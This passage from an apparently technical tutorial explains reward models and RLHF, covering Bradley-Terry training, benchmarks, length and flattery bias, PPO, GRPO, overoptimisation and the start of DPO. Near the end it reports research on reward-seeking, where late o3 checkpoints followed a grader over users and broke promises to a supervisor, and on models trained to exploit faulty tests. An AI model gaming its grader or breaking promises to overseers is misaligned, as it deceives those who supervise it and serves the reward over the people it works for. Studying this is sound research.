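For each training pair, the network scores both answers, and the Bradley-Terry loss $-\log \sigma(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l))$ compares the scores. Gradient descent adjusts w and usually the rest of the network. In one of Lambert's examples, the task is to explain in one sentence why the sky is blue. The preferred answer describes how air scatters short wavelengths, while the rejected one says "it's basically just physics". If their scores before training are 0.4 and 0.1, the predicted probability that the first answer is preferred is 57% and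 the loss is 0.55. If training moves the scores to 1.6 and 0, the probability rises to 83% and the loss falls to 0.18.

When a prompt has many ranked answers, developers put all pairs of those answers in the same batch and average their losses. Otherwise the network overfits to those answers, and prompts with more answers have more influence on training. Most developers make only one pass through the data, also to avoid overfitting. But Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, found that a second pass sometimes helps. Eight of the eighteen best reward models they list were trained with two passes.

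The last step is to centre the scores, since the loss fixes only their differences. Developers can subtract the mean score over a fixed set of answers, so that an average answer in that set scores 0. This makes the scores easier to handle in later training.

### Scoring answers that nobody compared

Classical Bradley-Terry has a separate parameter for each answer, so it cannot score an answer outside the data. A reward model instead learns weights w that all answers share. The score gap within a pair is w times the difference between the two answers' hidden states, so if the hidden states are held fixed, fitting w is ordinary logistic regression on those differences.

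Suppose the hidden state had only two entries, (0.9, 0.2) for the good explanation of the sky and (0.4, 0.8) for the bad one. The weights (2, −1) give these explanations scores of 1.6 and 0. The same weights give a new answer with the hidden state (0.7, 0.4) a score of 1.0, even though it appeared in no comparison. This score is useful only if answers with similar hidden states are similar in quality. Pre-training makes this plausible, because a network that predicts text well has to represent much of what the text means.

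### Sun, Shen and Ton on convergence and order

Sun and colleagues prove that this kind of generalisation works with enough data. They assume that each prompt and answer has a fixed embedding of d numbers, that the true reward is a smooth function of it, and that few pairs have preference probabilities close to 0 or 1. They train a small network on the embeddings with the Bradley-Terry loss. Its error is the KL divergence between the true and predicted preference probabilities, with a cap on extreme terms. Up to constants, the error after n comparisons is at most

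$$n^{-\frac{(1+a)k}{(1+a)k+d}} \, \log^2 n,$$

where k measures the smoothness of the reward and a measures how rare extreme probabilities are. This goes to zero as n grows, so the estimated score gaps approach the true ones. The bound on the gaps is tightest for evenly matched pairs. It contains the factor 1/(p(1 − p)), which is 4 when p is 0.5 and 51 when p is 0.98.

The theorem gives little information about datasets of realistic size. With d = 4,096, k = 2 and a = 1, the exponent is about −0.001. Increasing the number of comparisons from 40,000 to 40 million then reduces the first factor by less than 1%, while the logarithmic factor nearly triples. Reward models do learn from tens of thousands of pairs, probably because quality depends on far fewer than 4,096 directions in the embedding, but the theorem does not show this.

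Sun and colleagues' second argument is that a reward model need only rank answers correctly. In best-of-N sampling, for example, the language model generates N answers and the one with the highest score is kept, so scoring with any increasing transformation of the true reward gives the same choice. They call correct ranking "order consistency" and prove that a model that agrees closely enough with the raters' labels will mostly get the order right.

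The theorem's conditions are strict. With all its small constants set to 0.05, the model must match 99.75% of the labels, and raters must be right at least 97% of the time on 95% of the pairs. The theorem then guarantees the correct order for 70% of pairs. Human labels are much noisier than this, so the experiments are better evidence for the approach than the proof is.

A simpler method might be enough if only the order of the answers matters. Sun and colleagues split up the pairs, label every winner 1 and every loser 0, and train a classifier to predict the label from a single answer. The classifier estimates how often an answer beats a random opponent, and its log-odds serve as the reward. Any standard classifier works, including decision trees. In the earlier example with answers A, B and C, A won 20 of its 26 comparisons, B won 13 of 24 and C won 5 of 26, so their log-odds are 1.20,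 0.17 and −1.44. The order is the same as under Bradley-Terry, but the gaps are 1.04 and 1.60 instead of 0.69 and 1.10.

The experiments cover more than 12,000 runs. They use three language models (Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B), each with and without supervised fine-tuning, and prompts from the helpful and harmless parts of HH-RLHF. An existing "golden" reward model, with added noise, replaces the human rater and supplies between 5,000 and 40,000 labels. The experiments measure how much the golden score improves when the new reward model picks the best of 500 answers.

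The classifiers usually did better than Bradley-Terry, and their performance fell less as the labels became noisier. Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. The classifiers also did better at every dataset size, but those runs all used the same fairly high noise level, which favours the classifiers.

Comparing answers to *different* prompts gave better reward models than comparing answers to the same prompt, especially when the answers to each prompt were similar. This may not hold for human raters. The golden model scores every answer, so it can compare a poem with a piece of tax advice, but a person may have no stable opinion about which is better. The best-of-500 test also does not cover reinforcement learning, where the size of a reward matters as well as its rank.

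### Accuracy and benchmarks

The basic test of a reward model is its accuracy on held-out pairs, the share in which the preferred answer gets the higher score. Rater error limits this figure. If 25% of the test labels are wrong, a perfect model scores 75%, and a model that ranks 90% of pairs correctly scores 70%.

Public benchmarks reduce this problem by using answers that are verifiably right or wrong. RewardBench 2, from Malik and colleagues, has 1,865 prompts. For most of them, the model must pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. RM-Bench has 1,327 prompts, each with three good and three bad answers that differ in length and formatting. At its hard level, the bad answer has the more impressive style. RM-Bench also includes harmless questions that look dangerous, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, where the right response is to help (*Patterning in Practice*,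 2026). JudgeBench has 620 pairs and, according to *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026), emphasises factual and logical correctness over taste.

In 2025, the best model on RewardBench 2 was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, with 84.1%. Its weakest area was precise instructions, such as answering without the letter u, where it got 66.3%. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-RM*, compared it with newer systems:

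| System | Type | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Single score | 84.1 | 92.8 | 80.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Language model prompted as judge | 81.1 | 89.8 | 80.8 |
| Auto-Rubric-Qwen3-32B | Judge with rubrics | 82.3 | 88.1 | 80.9 |
| Skill-RM with Qwen3.5-27B | Judge with rubrics, checklists and tools | 85.0 | 91.5 | 82.1 |

A small 2025 model that outputs a single score nearly matches a judge more than three times its size that takes many steps to produce a judgment.

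### Do the benchmarks predict the trained policy?

Benchmark scores predict fairly well how reward models perform in best-of-N sampling. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to choose among 16 answers to each question from seven standard tests. The correlation between a model's RewardBench 2 score and the quality of its choices was 0.87.

The results were different for reinforcement learning, where the same team trained one language model against 17 reward models with PPO, a standard algorithm. Reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced policies of about the same quality. Policy quality dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different line of models than the policy, or had trained on different kinds of prompts. Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely improved the policy. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply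 a good reward model's training recipe to their own base model instead of downloading the top scorer.

Other groups found similar gaps between benchmark scores and policy quality. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that among top models, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse policies. In *R-Align* (2026), two judges scored similarly on three benchmarks, and the reward rose steadily in training with either one. But the policy trained with one of them collapsed on tests of general ability, science, code and instruction following.

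One reason is that accuracy counts all mistakes equally. Ranking two answers in the wrong order does little harm if the policy almost never generates them, while overrating a bad answer that it generates often can ruin training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proposes measures of accuracy that weight mistakes by their likely harm. These usually correlate better with the quality of the policy, but the correlation can still be weak. A benchmark can therefore rule out poor reward models, but choosing between good ones requires a trial training run.

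### Length and flattery

The preferred answers are longer on average in all three datasets in the first table, by 69% in Arena Human Preference, 18% in HelpSteer3 and 8% in HH-RLHF. Longer answers may often be better, but the network can lower its loss by rewarding length itself.

A simple test for length bias is to compare the reward model with a rule that always picks the longer answer. If the rule matches the held-out labels about as well as the model does, the model may have learned little beyond a preference for length. The hard level of RM-Bench uses pairs in which style favours the worse answer, and *RM-Bench* (2024) found that reward models with higher accuracy on these pairs produced policies that relied less on style.

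Remedies for length bias include adding pairs in which the shorter answer is better, using a larger reward model and penalising length. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a policy trained against a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised its scores by writing longer answers, while answer lengths stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one. Chang and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the scores of overlong answers, but only when the original score was positive. Under this rule, which overlong answers are penalised depends on the zero point of the scores, which is arbitrary.

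In the same way, if raters tend to prefer answers that agree with the user, the network learns to score flattery higher. One can test for this by scoring a correct and a mistaken answer to a factual question, then adding a sentence to the prompt in which the user states the mistaken view and scoring both again. If the correct answer leads by 2.0 at first and by 0.5 afterwards, its predicted probability of winning has fallen from 88% to 62%, although the facts are the same. The test compares the gaps rather than the raw scores because the added sentence changes the prompt.

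To keep the reward model from favouring agreement over accuracy, developers can collect pairs in which the agreeable answer is wrong and the blunt one is right, and tell raters to check the facts before they choose. They also need pairs in which the user is right, or the reward model may learn to reward contradiction.

### Uncalibrated scores and unfamiliar answers

A reward model's scores often imply more certainty than raters have. When Chang and colleagues scored HH-RLHF with a Skywork model, the preferred answers scored 4.18 higher on average than the rejected ones. Under Bradley-Terry, a gap of that size means the preferred answer would win 98.5% of comparisons, far more agreement than human raters usually reach.

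A calibration test groups held-out pairs by predicted probability and compares the predictions in each group with the actual preferences. Among pairs with a prediction of 90%, the predicted winner should be preferred 90% of the time. If the score gaps are consistently too large, dividing all scores by a constant fitted on held-out pairs improves calibration without changing the ranking. In RLHF, halving the scores has the same effect as doubling the KL penalty coefficient β.

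RewardBench 2 contains a related test, with questions that have several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A good reward model scores every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong exceeds the differences among the right answers. A model that scores "red" far above "green" would train the policy to always answer "red".

Developers can also build strength of preference into the loss. For Llama 2, Meta subtracted a margin m from the score gap:

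$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l) - m\big)$$

If raters gave the two answers a 5 and a 2, the margin m could be 3, so the network must score them further apart to reach the same loss. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because its benefit shrank at larger scale.

The hardest fault to fix in a reward model is inaccurate scoring of answers unlike its training data. Reinforcement learning makes this worse because the policy moves towards answers the reward model overrates, a problem called overoptimisation. Measuring accuracy on held-out pairs from the same source as the training data cannot reveal the fault, so developers need to label fresh answers from the current policy and measure accuracy on those.

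Chang and colleagues ran into the problem when they trained on prompts from HelpSteer3, which are more varied and complex than those of HH-RLHF. The reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. They went back to the HH-RLHF prompts, which the reward model could score reliably. The other remedy is to collect new pairs from the current policy and retrain the reward model, which costs more but lets developers use a wider range of prompts.

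### Judges, rubrics and automatic checks

By 2026, a learned preference score is often only one of several rewards used in training. Chang and colleagues train their model in eight stages, beginning with supervised fine-tuning. The rewards then come from answer checkers for reasoning, tests for code, and a language model that judges instruction following against a rubric, a written list of criteria. Later stages train the model to use tools, and the learned preference score comes last. The rewards that are hardest to cheat generally come first, so that the model spends less time training against the ones it could exploit.

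Where no checker exists, a model can be trained to check answers. Lambert describes two kinds of reward model that do this without preference pairs. Outcome reward models train on solutions labelled right or wrong, and process reward models train on a label for each step of the reasoning.

Generative judges write out an assessment before giving a verdict. They can compare an answer with a reference, work through a checklist or run code, which a network that outputs one number cannot do. Their advantage is clearest on detailed instructions. IF-RewardBench measures how well a judge's ranking of answers matches the correct ranking, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. On this benchmark, the Skywork model scored 0.13, Qwen3.5-27B 0.41 and Skill-RM 0.52.

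More guidance does not always help a judge. In *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), a judge with 4 billion parameters averaged 56.5% on five parts of RewardBench 2 without a rubric, and 51.3% with rubrics it had generated itself. When Chen and colleagues pasted all their rubrics and other resources into their judge's prompt, its average over three benchmarks fell from 83.9 to 81.0. Letting the judge look up only what it needed raised the average to 86.2. The extra steps make each verdict slower and use more compute, which matters in reinforcement learning, where the judge may have to score thousands of answers per update.

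Learned preference scores remain useful for qualities that no program can check, such as tone, concision and good prose. In the last stage of Chang and colleagues' recipe, training against the Skywork score raised the win rate, as judged by a language model, from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard open-ended prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. The other benchmarks they tracked in this stage changed by at most 1.3 points. The official release built on the same base model still scored higher on creative writing, at 60.3%, and the team had not tried a reward model tuned for style.

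## Training a language model against the reward with reinforcement learning

With a reward model in hand, developers train the policy to write answers that score well without moving too far from the reference model. The standard objective is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

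Without the reward term, the best policy would be the reference model itself, including its faults. The KL term keeps the policy near answers that the reward model can score reliably, and it preserves variety. If β were zero, the best policy would put all its probability on the top-scoring answer. Raheja and Pochhi point out that such a policy leaves out whatever a minority of raters preferred.

### The exact solution

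For a single prompt, both terms fit into one sum over answers:

$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log q(y)\big]$$

Here q(y) stands for $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. It is almost a probability distribution, except that its values don't add up to 1. Dividing it by its total, Z(x), fixes that:

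$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The objective then equals $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. Z(x) does not depend on the policy, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* maximises the objective.

Suppose the reference model writes the earlier answers A, B and C, whose scores are 1.79, 1.10 and 0, with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. At β = 1, the exponentials of the scores are the Bradley-Terry strengths 6, 3 and 1. Multiplying these by the reference probabilities gives 1.2, 0.9 and 0.5, which sum to Z = 2.6. Dividing by Z gives the optimal probabilities 0.46, 0.35 and 0.19. Lowering β to 0.5 squares the strengths to 36, 9 and 1, so Z becomes 10.4 and the optimal probabilities become 0.69, 0.26 and 0.05.

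Here is how three policies do at β = 1:

| Policy | Average reward | KL divergence | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Optimum | 1.21 | 0.25 | 0.96 |
| Always answers A | 1.79 | 1.61 | 0.18 |

Always giving the best answer, A, does worse than no training at all, because the reference model rarely writes A. Adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt multiplies Z(x) and every numerator by the same factor, so it doesn't change the optimum. DPO rearranges the same formula to express the reward in terms of the policy.

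### Why training needs sampling

Z(x) is easy to compute when there are only three possible answers. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible texts of 100 tokens, and the sum for Z(x) includes the reference probability and reward of every one.

Averaging $e^{r/\beta}$ over answers sampled from the reference model gives an estimate of Z(x). Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, found that reward estimates based on this average usually settled within a thousand samples per prompt. A small β requires more samples, because a few rare, high-scoring answers then dominate the average. Each estimate covers only one prompt, and generating a thousand answers to every user's question would be far too slow. Training instead changes the network's weights so that a single sample comes from a better distribution.

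The gradient of the average reward can't pass through the sampled text, because picking a token is a discrete choice. Policy-gradient methods avoid the problem with an identity that follows from $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$:

$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[R(x,y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[R(x,y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

Here R is the reward minus the KL penalty for that answer, $r(x,y) - \beta \log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$. In practice, one samples some answers, computes R for each, and adjusts each answer's log-probability in proportion to R, without computing Z(x).

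Raw rewards make these updates very noisy. If the scores were 101.79, 101.10 and 100, each update would strongly raise the probability of whichever answer was sampled, and answer A would stand out as the best only after averaging over a great many samples. Subtracting a baseline, usually an estimate of the policy's expected reward on that prompt, reduces the noise without changing the average gradient. The reward minus the baseline is called the advantage, and it is positive for answers that score better than expected.

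### One training step of PPO

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) was introduced in 2017 and became the standard algorithm for RLHF. Suppose the policy answers "light blue" to the question about the sky's colour, with the same token probabilities as earlier, 0.2 for "light", 0.9 for "blue" and 0.8 for the end marker. One PPO step then goes as follows.

1. The policy writes answers to a batch of prompts, and the program stores the probability of every token.
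2. The reward model scores each finished answer. Say "light blue" gets 1.5. This score counts as a reward for the last token.
3. The program subtracts the KL term token by token. If the reference model gave "light" a probability of 0.1 and agreed on the other two tokens, then at β = 0.1 the penalty on "light" is 0.1 × log(0.2/0.1) = 0.07. The total reward is 1.43.
4. A second network, the value network, predicts at each position how much reward is still to come. If it predicted 1.0 before the first token, the advantage of "light" is 0.43. If it predicted 1.2 after reading "light", the advantage of "blue" is 1.5 − 1.2 = 0.30.
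5. For each token, the program compares the probability under the current weights with the stored one, and limits how much the policy can gain by changing it.
6. Gradient steps update the policy, and also train the value network to predict the rewards that the answers actually received.

Step 4 is a simplification. PPO normally uses generalised advantage estimation, which replaces part of the observed reward with the value network's later predictions. This reduces noise in the advantage estimate but introduces some of the value network's errors.

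The limit in step 5 gives PPO its name. Write ρ for the ratio of a token's current probability to its stored one, and A for its advantage. PPO maximises the average over tokens of

$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A\big),$$

where clip cuts off values outside the given range. With ε = 0.2, the policy gains nothing by raising "light" from 0.2 to more than 0.24. If the advantage were negative, it would gain nothing by lowering "light" below 0.16. The minimum matters when an update has gone the wrong way. If a token with a negative advantage has become more likely, the unclipped term applies and the gradient pushes the token back down.

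Developers usually take several gradient steps on each batch, so after the first step the policy differs from the model that generated the answers. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) explains that maximising the ratio term without a limit would cause excessively large updates. Clipping restricts how far the policy moves in one round, in addition to the KL penalty, which restricts its distance from the reference model over the whole run.

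### GRPO and the models in memory

The value network is expensive. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), it is typically as large as the policy. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, does without it. The policy writes a group of G answers to the same prompt, and the group's own average serves as the baseline. *Adaptive Group Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the advantage of answer i as

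$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

If the group is A, B and C, the mean score is 0.96, the standard deviation is 0.74, and the advantages are 1.12, 0.18 and −1.31. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage. The rest works as in PPO, including the clipping, except that the KL penalty is a separate term in the loss instead of being subtracted from the reward.

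| Model | Purpose | Updated during training | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Writes the answers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reference model | Supplies the KL term | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reward model | Scores the answers | No | Yes | Yes |
| Value network | Predicts the reward | Yes | Yes | No |

Stiennon and colleagues used four networks of the same size in their summarisation work, so their largest run involved four models of 6.7 billion parameters each. That run took about 320 GPU-days. They kept the value network separate from the policy because sharing parameters let early value updates damage what the policy had learned in pre-training.

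GRPO does not need a value network, but it has weaknesses of its own. With pass-or-fail rewards, if every answer in a group passes or every answer fails, all the advantages are zero and the reward contributes no gradient. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) handles this by collecting answers with nonzero advantages until there are enough for a full batch. Learned reward models rarely give exact ties, but dividing by the standard deviation can magnify small differences in their scores. Scores of 1.00, 1.01 and 1.02 give the same advantages as scores of 0, 1 and 2, so random differences between near-equal answers count as much as real ones.

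Dividing by the standard deviation also changes the objective. Halving all the scores leaves the GRPO advantages unchanged, whereas in the original objective it has the same effect as doubling β. GRPO's optimum is therefore not exactly the π\* derived above. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the advantages also depend on the group size and on the convention for the standard deviation. In the example, dividing by G − 1 instead of G lowers A's advantage from 1.12 to 0.92. The paper also reports a known bias in GRPO's objective that can favour longer answers.

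### From Atari games to InstructGPT

Christiano and colleagues showed in 2017 that reinforcement learning could work with rewards learned from human choices. Their agents learned Atari games and simulated robot movement without access to the true reward, from human feedback on less than 1% of their interactions with the environment.

Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to summaries in 2020. Their 6.7-billion-parameter model, trained only on Reddit posts, summarised news articles almost as well as a model of the same size fine-tuned on news summaries.

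OpenAI extended the method to general instructions with InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The team started from GPT-3 and used about 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for PPO. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

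That comparison mixes the effects of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Comparing the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT with the supervised model of the same size isolates the effect of reinforcement learning, and raters preferred InstructGPT 73% of the time. Raters who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences, so the model had not just learned the tastes of the original 40 or so contractors.

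PPO also made the model worse on some standard tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues reduced the damage by adding a term to the objective that rewards the policy for predicting ordinary pre-training text. The added term barely affected the raters' preferences.

### What overoptimisation looks like

The reward model's mistakes become more important as training goes on. Add a fourth answer, D, to the example. It is as bad as C, with a true score of 0, but it is unlike anything in the comparison data, and the reward model mistakenly gives it a 4. The reference model writes D once in a thousand answers (and C slightly less often than before). The formula for π\* then gives these results:

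| Policy | Share of D among answers | Average score from the reward model | Average true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.1% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Optimum at β = 2 | 0.5% | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 2% | 1.27 | 1.18 |
| Optimum at β = 0.5 | 22% | 2.08 | 1.19 |
| Optimum at β = 0.25 | 97% | 3.93 | 0.05 |

The reward model's score keeps rising while the true score rises, levels off and collapses. This is overoptimisation.

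Monteiro Paes and colleagues derive a general rule that the loss of true reward depends on $e^{\text{error}/\beta}$, where the error is the reward model's score minus the true one. The loss therefore grows exponentially with the error, and also grows as β gets smaller.

Stiennon and colleagues saw the same pattern with human raters when they trained policies with different KL penalties against an early version of their reward model. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but stronger optimisation made them worse, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the raters' preferences.

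### Fitting the curve

Measuring this precisely would take a huge number of human labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. Finally, they optimised policies against a proxy and scored the policies' answers with the gold model.

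They used both PPO and best-of-N sampling. Best-of-N also moves the distribution away from the reference model, by a KL divergence of about log N − (N − 1)/N, or 5.9 for N = 1,000. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted the gain in gold score with

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d).$$

The coefficients a and b differ between the two methods. The coefficient a measures the initial improvement, and b measures how quickly errors offset it. If a were 1 and b were 0.2 for best-of-N, the gold score would peak at d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25, and return to its starting level at d = 5. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and the formula then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning fails close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

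Larger proxies had smaller values of b, so policies could move further before the gold score fell. More data helped too, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance, whatever their size. Surprisingly, gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence for policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters.

If the proxy differed from the gold score only by independent Gaussian noise, raising the proxy score would still raise the gold score on average. With noise of the same variance as the gold score, a proxy gain of 2 would bring an average gold gain of 1. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the fall in the gold score to answers outside the proxy's training data, where a pattern such as "longer is better" no longer holds, as in the extreme case of answer D.

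The experiments use a gold model in place of human raters, so its mistakes count as correct by definition. They also leave out any gap between what raters choose and what they want. The models date from 2022 and had at most 6 billion parameters, so the shape of the curves is a better guide today than the exact numbers.

### How much a reward model can deliver

Gao and colleagues found no simple law for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one. In their model, the true scores of different answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If M is the number of comparisons, K the allowed KL divergence, and p the fraction of answers that are relevant to a given prompt, the gain in true reward is at most

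$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and give the policy no useful information about any others. If rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the best of m answers scores about σ√(2 log m) above the average. Once the policy's KL divergence from the reference model, K, exceeds log m, moving further from that model brings no more true reward. Doubling the number of comparisons therefore raises the useful KL divergence by only about log 2 ≈ 0.69.

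Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy with noise-free labels, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score, against 57% for a straight line in M. A curve in log M did almost as well, at 99.0%, but √(log M) fitted better for the larger proxies when the labels were noise-free. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would increase it by only 40%.

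The theory is pessimistic in one respect because it treats scores as independent, so a comparison gives no information about similar answers. The experiments selected or reweighted up to 8,192 sampled answers per prompt, without human raters or policy training.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues set aside the reward model's errors and ask how much reward any method can gain for a given KL divergence. For the optimal policy, the answer is exact:

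$$\text{gain} = \beta\,\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi^*)\big]$$

In the three-answer example at β = 1, the divergences are 0.25 and 0.27, which add up to the gain of 0.52, from 0.69 to 1.21. The gain also equals a covariance under the reference model, so developers can estimate it from the reference model's answers before training.

They compared this limit with the results of actual methods, using a 1-billion-parameter model for summarisation and a 7-billion-parameter model for safe responses to harmful prompts. Best-of-N came close to the limit at every KL divergence, but it needed almost 10,000 samples per prompt at the highest, which makes it impractical for everyday use. PPO, GRPO and DPO stayed well below the limit, even after an extensive search for good settings.

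A policy closer to the limit is not necessarily better, because the reward is only the reward model's score. Gao and colleagues found that PPO needs more KL divergence than best-of-N both to improve and to overoptimise. At equal proxy scores, the two methods' gold scores were much more similar, and PPO's peak was slightly higher. A more efficient algorithm would therefore also start exploiting the reward model's mistakes sooner.

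### Penalties, early stopping and ensembles

In the example with answer D, the policy collapses when β is 0.25 but improves when β is 0.5. Gao and colleagues, however, found that the KL penalty had no advantage over stopping the training earlier. Policies at the same KL divergence had the same gold score, with or without a penalty. The penalised runs also had a larger gap between proxy and gold scores, so the team set β to zero in its other PPO experiments. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings. On this evidence, the penalty helps to control how far the policy moves from its starting point but does not produce a better policy at a given KL divergence.

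Early stopping is simple, but developers have to know when to stop. They can't rely on the reward model's score, which keeps rising after the quality of the answers has peaked. They need an independent signal, such as human comparisons of answers from successive checkpoints.

Those new comparisons can also be used to train a new reward model. If a run covers a distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model for each, Gao and colleagues' formula predicts an extra gold score of $b\,d \log k$. This assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay the same in every stage and that the distances add up, which Gao and colleagues did not test.

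An ensemble averages the scores of several reward models. Suppose four models agree on A, B and C, but only one overrates D. The average score for D is then 1 instead of 4, and at β = 0.25 the optimal policy reaches a true score of 1.73 instead of 0.05. If all four overrate D, averaging changes nothing. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that averaging n reward models shrinks independent errors in proportion to 1/√n but does not remove shared errors. Reward models in an ensemble often start from the same language model, so they are likely to share errors. In earlier experiments, Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it.

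### Policies that learn to please the grader

Even with more accurate rewards, two policies can earn the same reward for different reasons. One may do what its developers intend, while the other predicts what the grader will reward and does that. Nobody can tell them apart by their answers as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model follows its grader over its users. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards one coding style and users who prefer another. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. If each copy then writes code in the style that its own grader supposedly rewards, the model is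 following the grader over the users, which the researchers call reward-seeking.

They applied the test to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided more with the grader, whether it was in conflict with users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so it is unlikely that later checkpoints had merely become better at absorbing the documents.

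Another experiment set honesty against finishing the task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then could complete its work only by breaking the promise:

| Checkpoint | Promises broken when the grader supposedly rewards finishing the task | Promises broken when it supposedly rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In both cases, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as preferring the opposite. The late checkpoint's honesty therefore depended largely on whether it expected honesty to be rewarded. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar result.

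Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three models that they had trained, one to please the grader, one the users and one the leadership. It usually identified the right target, but on three of four evaluations the model trained to please users appeared to lean slightly towards the grader. The increase during o3's training was clear on some evaluations and doubtful on others. The tests involved coding tasks and automatic graders, so they are only indirect evidence about policies trained against a preference reward model.

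Training that rewards cheating appears to make language models more likely to follow a grader's supposed preferences. Højmark and colleagues studied two models that other researchers had trained to exploit faulty tests, and measured how much more often each model used a coding style when the grader supposedly favoured it. The difference was 86 percentage points for the trained version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, up from 33 in the original, and 15 points for the trained version of Kimi K2.5, up from 2.

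## Training directly on preference pairs with DPO

RLHF fits a reward model to people's comparisons and then trains a policy to score well on it. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues merged the two steps in direct preference optimisation (DPO). The formula that gives the optimal policy for any reward function can be inverted to give a reward for which a given policy is optimal. DPO fits this reward to the comparisons. Since the reward is calculated from the policy's own probabilities, fitting it trains the policy.

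### From the optimal policy to the loss

The optimal policy π\* multiplies each answer's reference probability by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and divides the result by Z(x). Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

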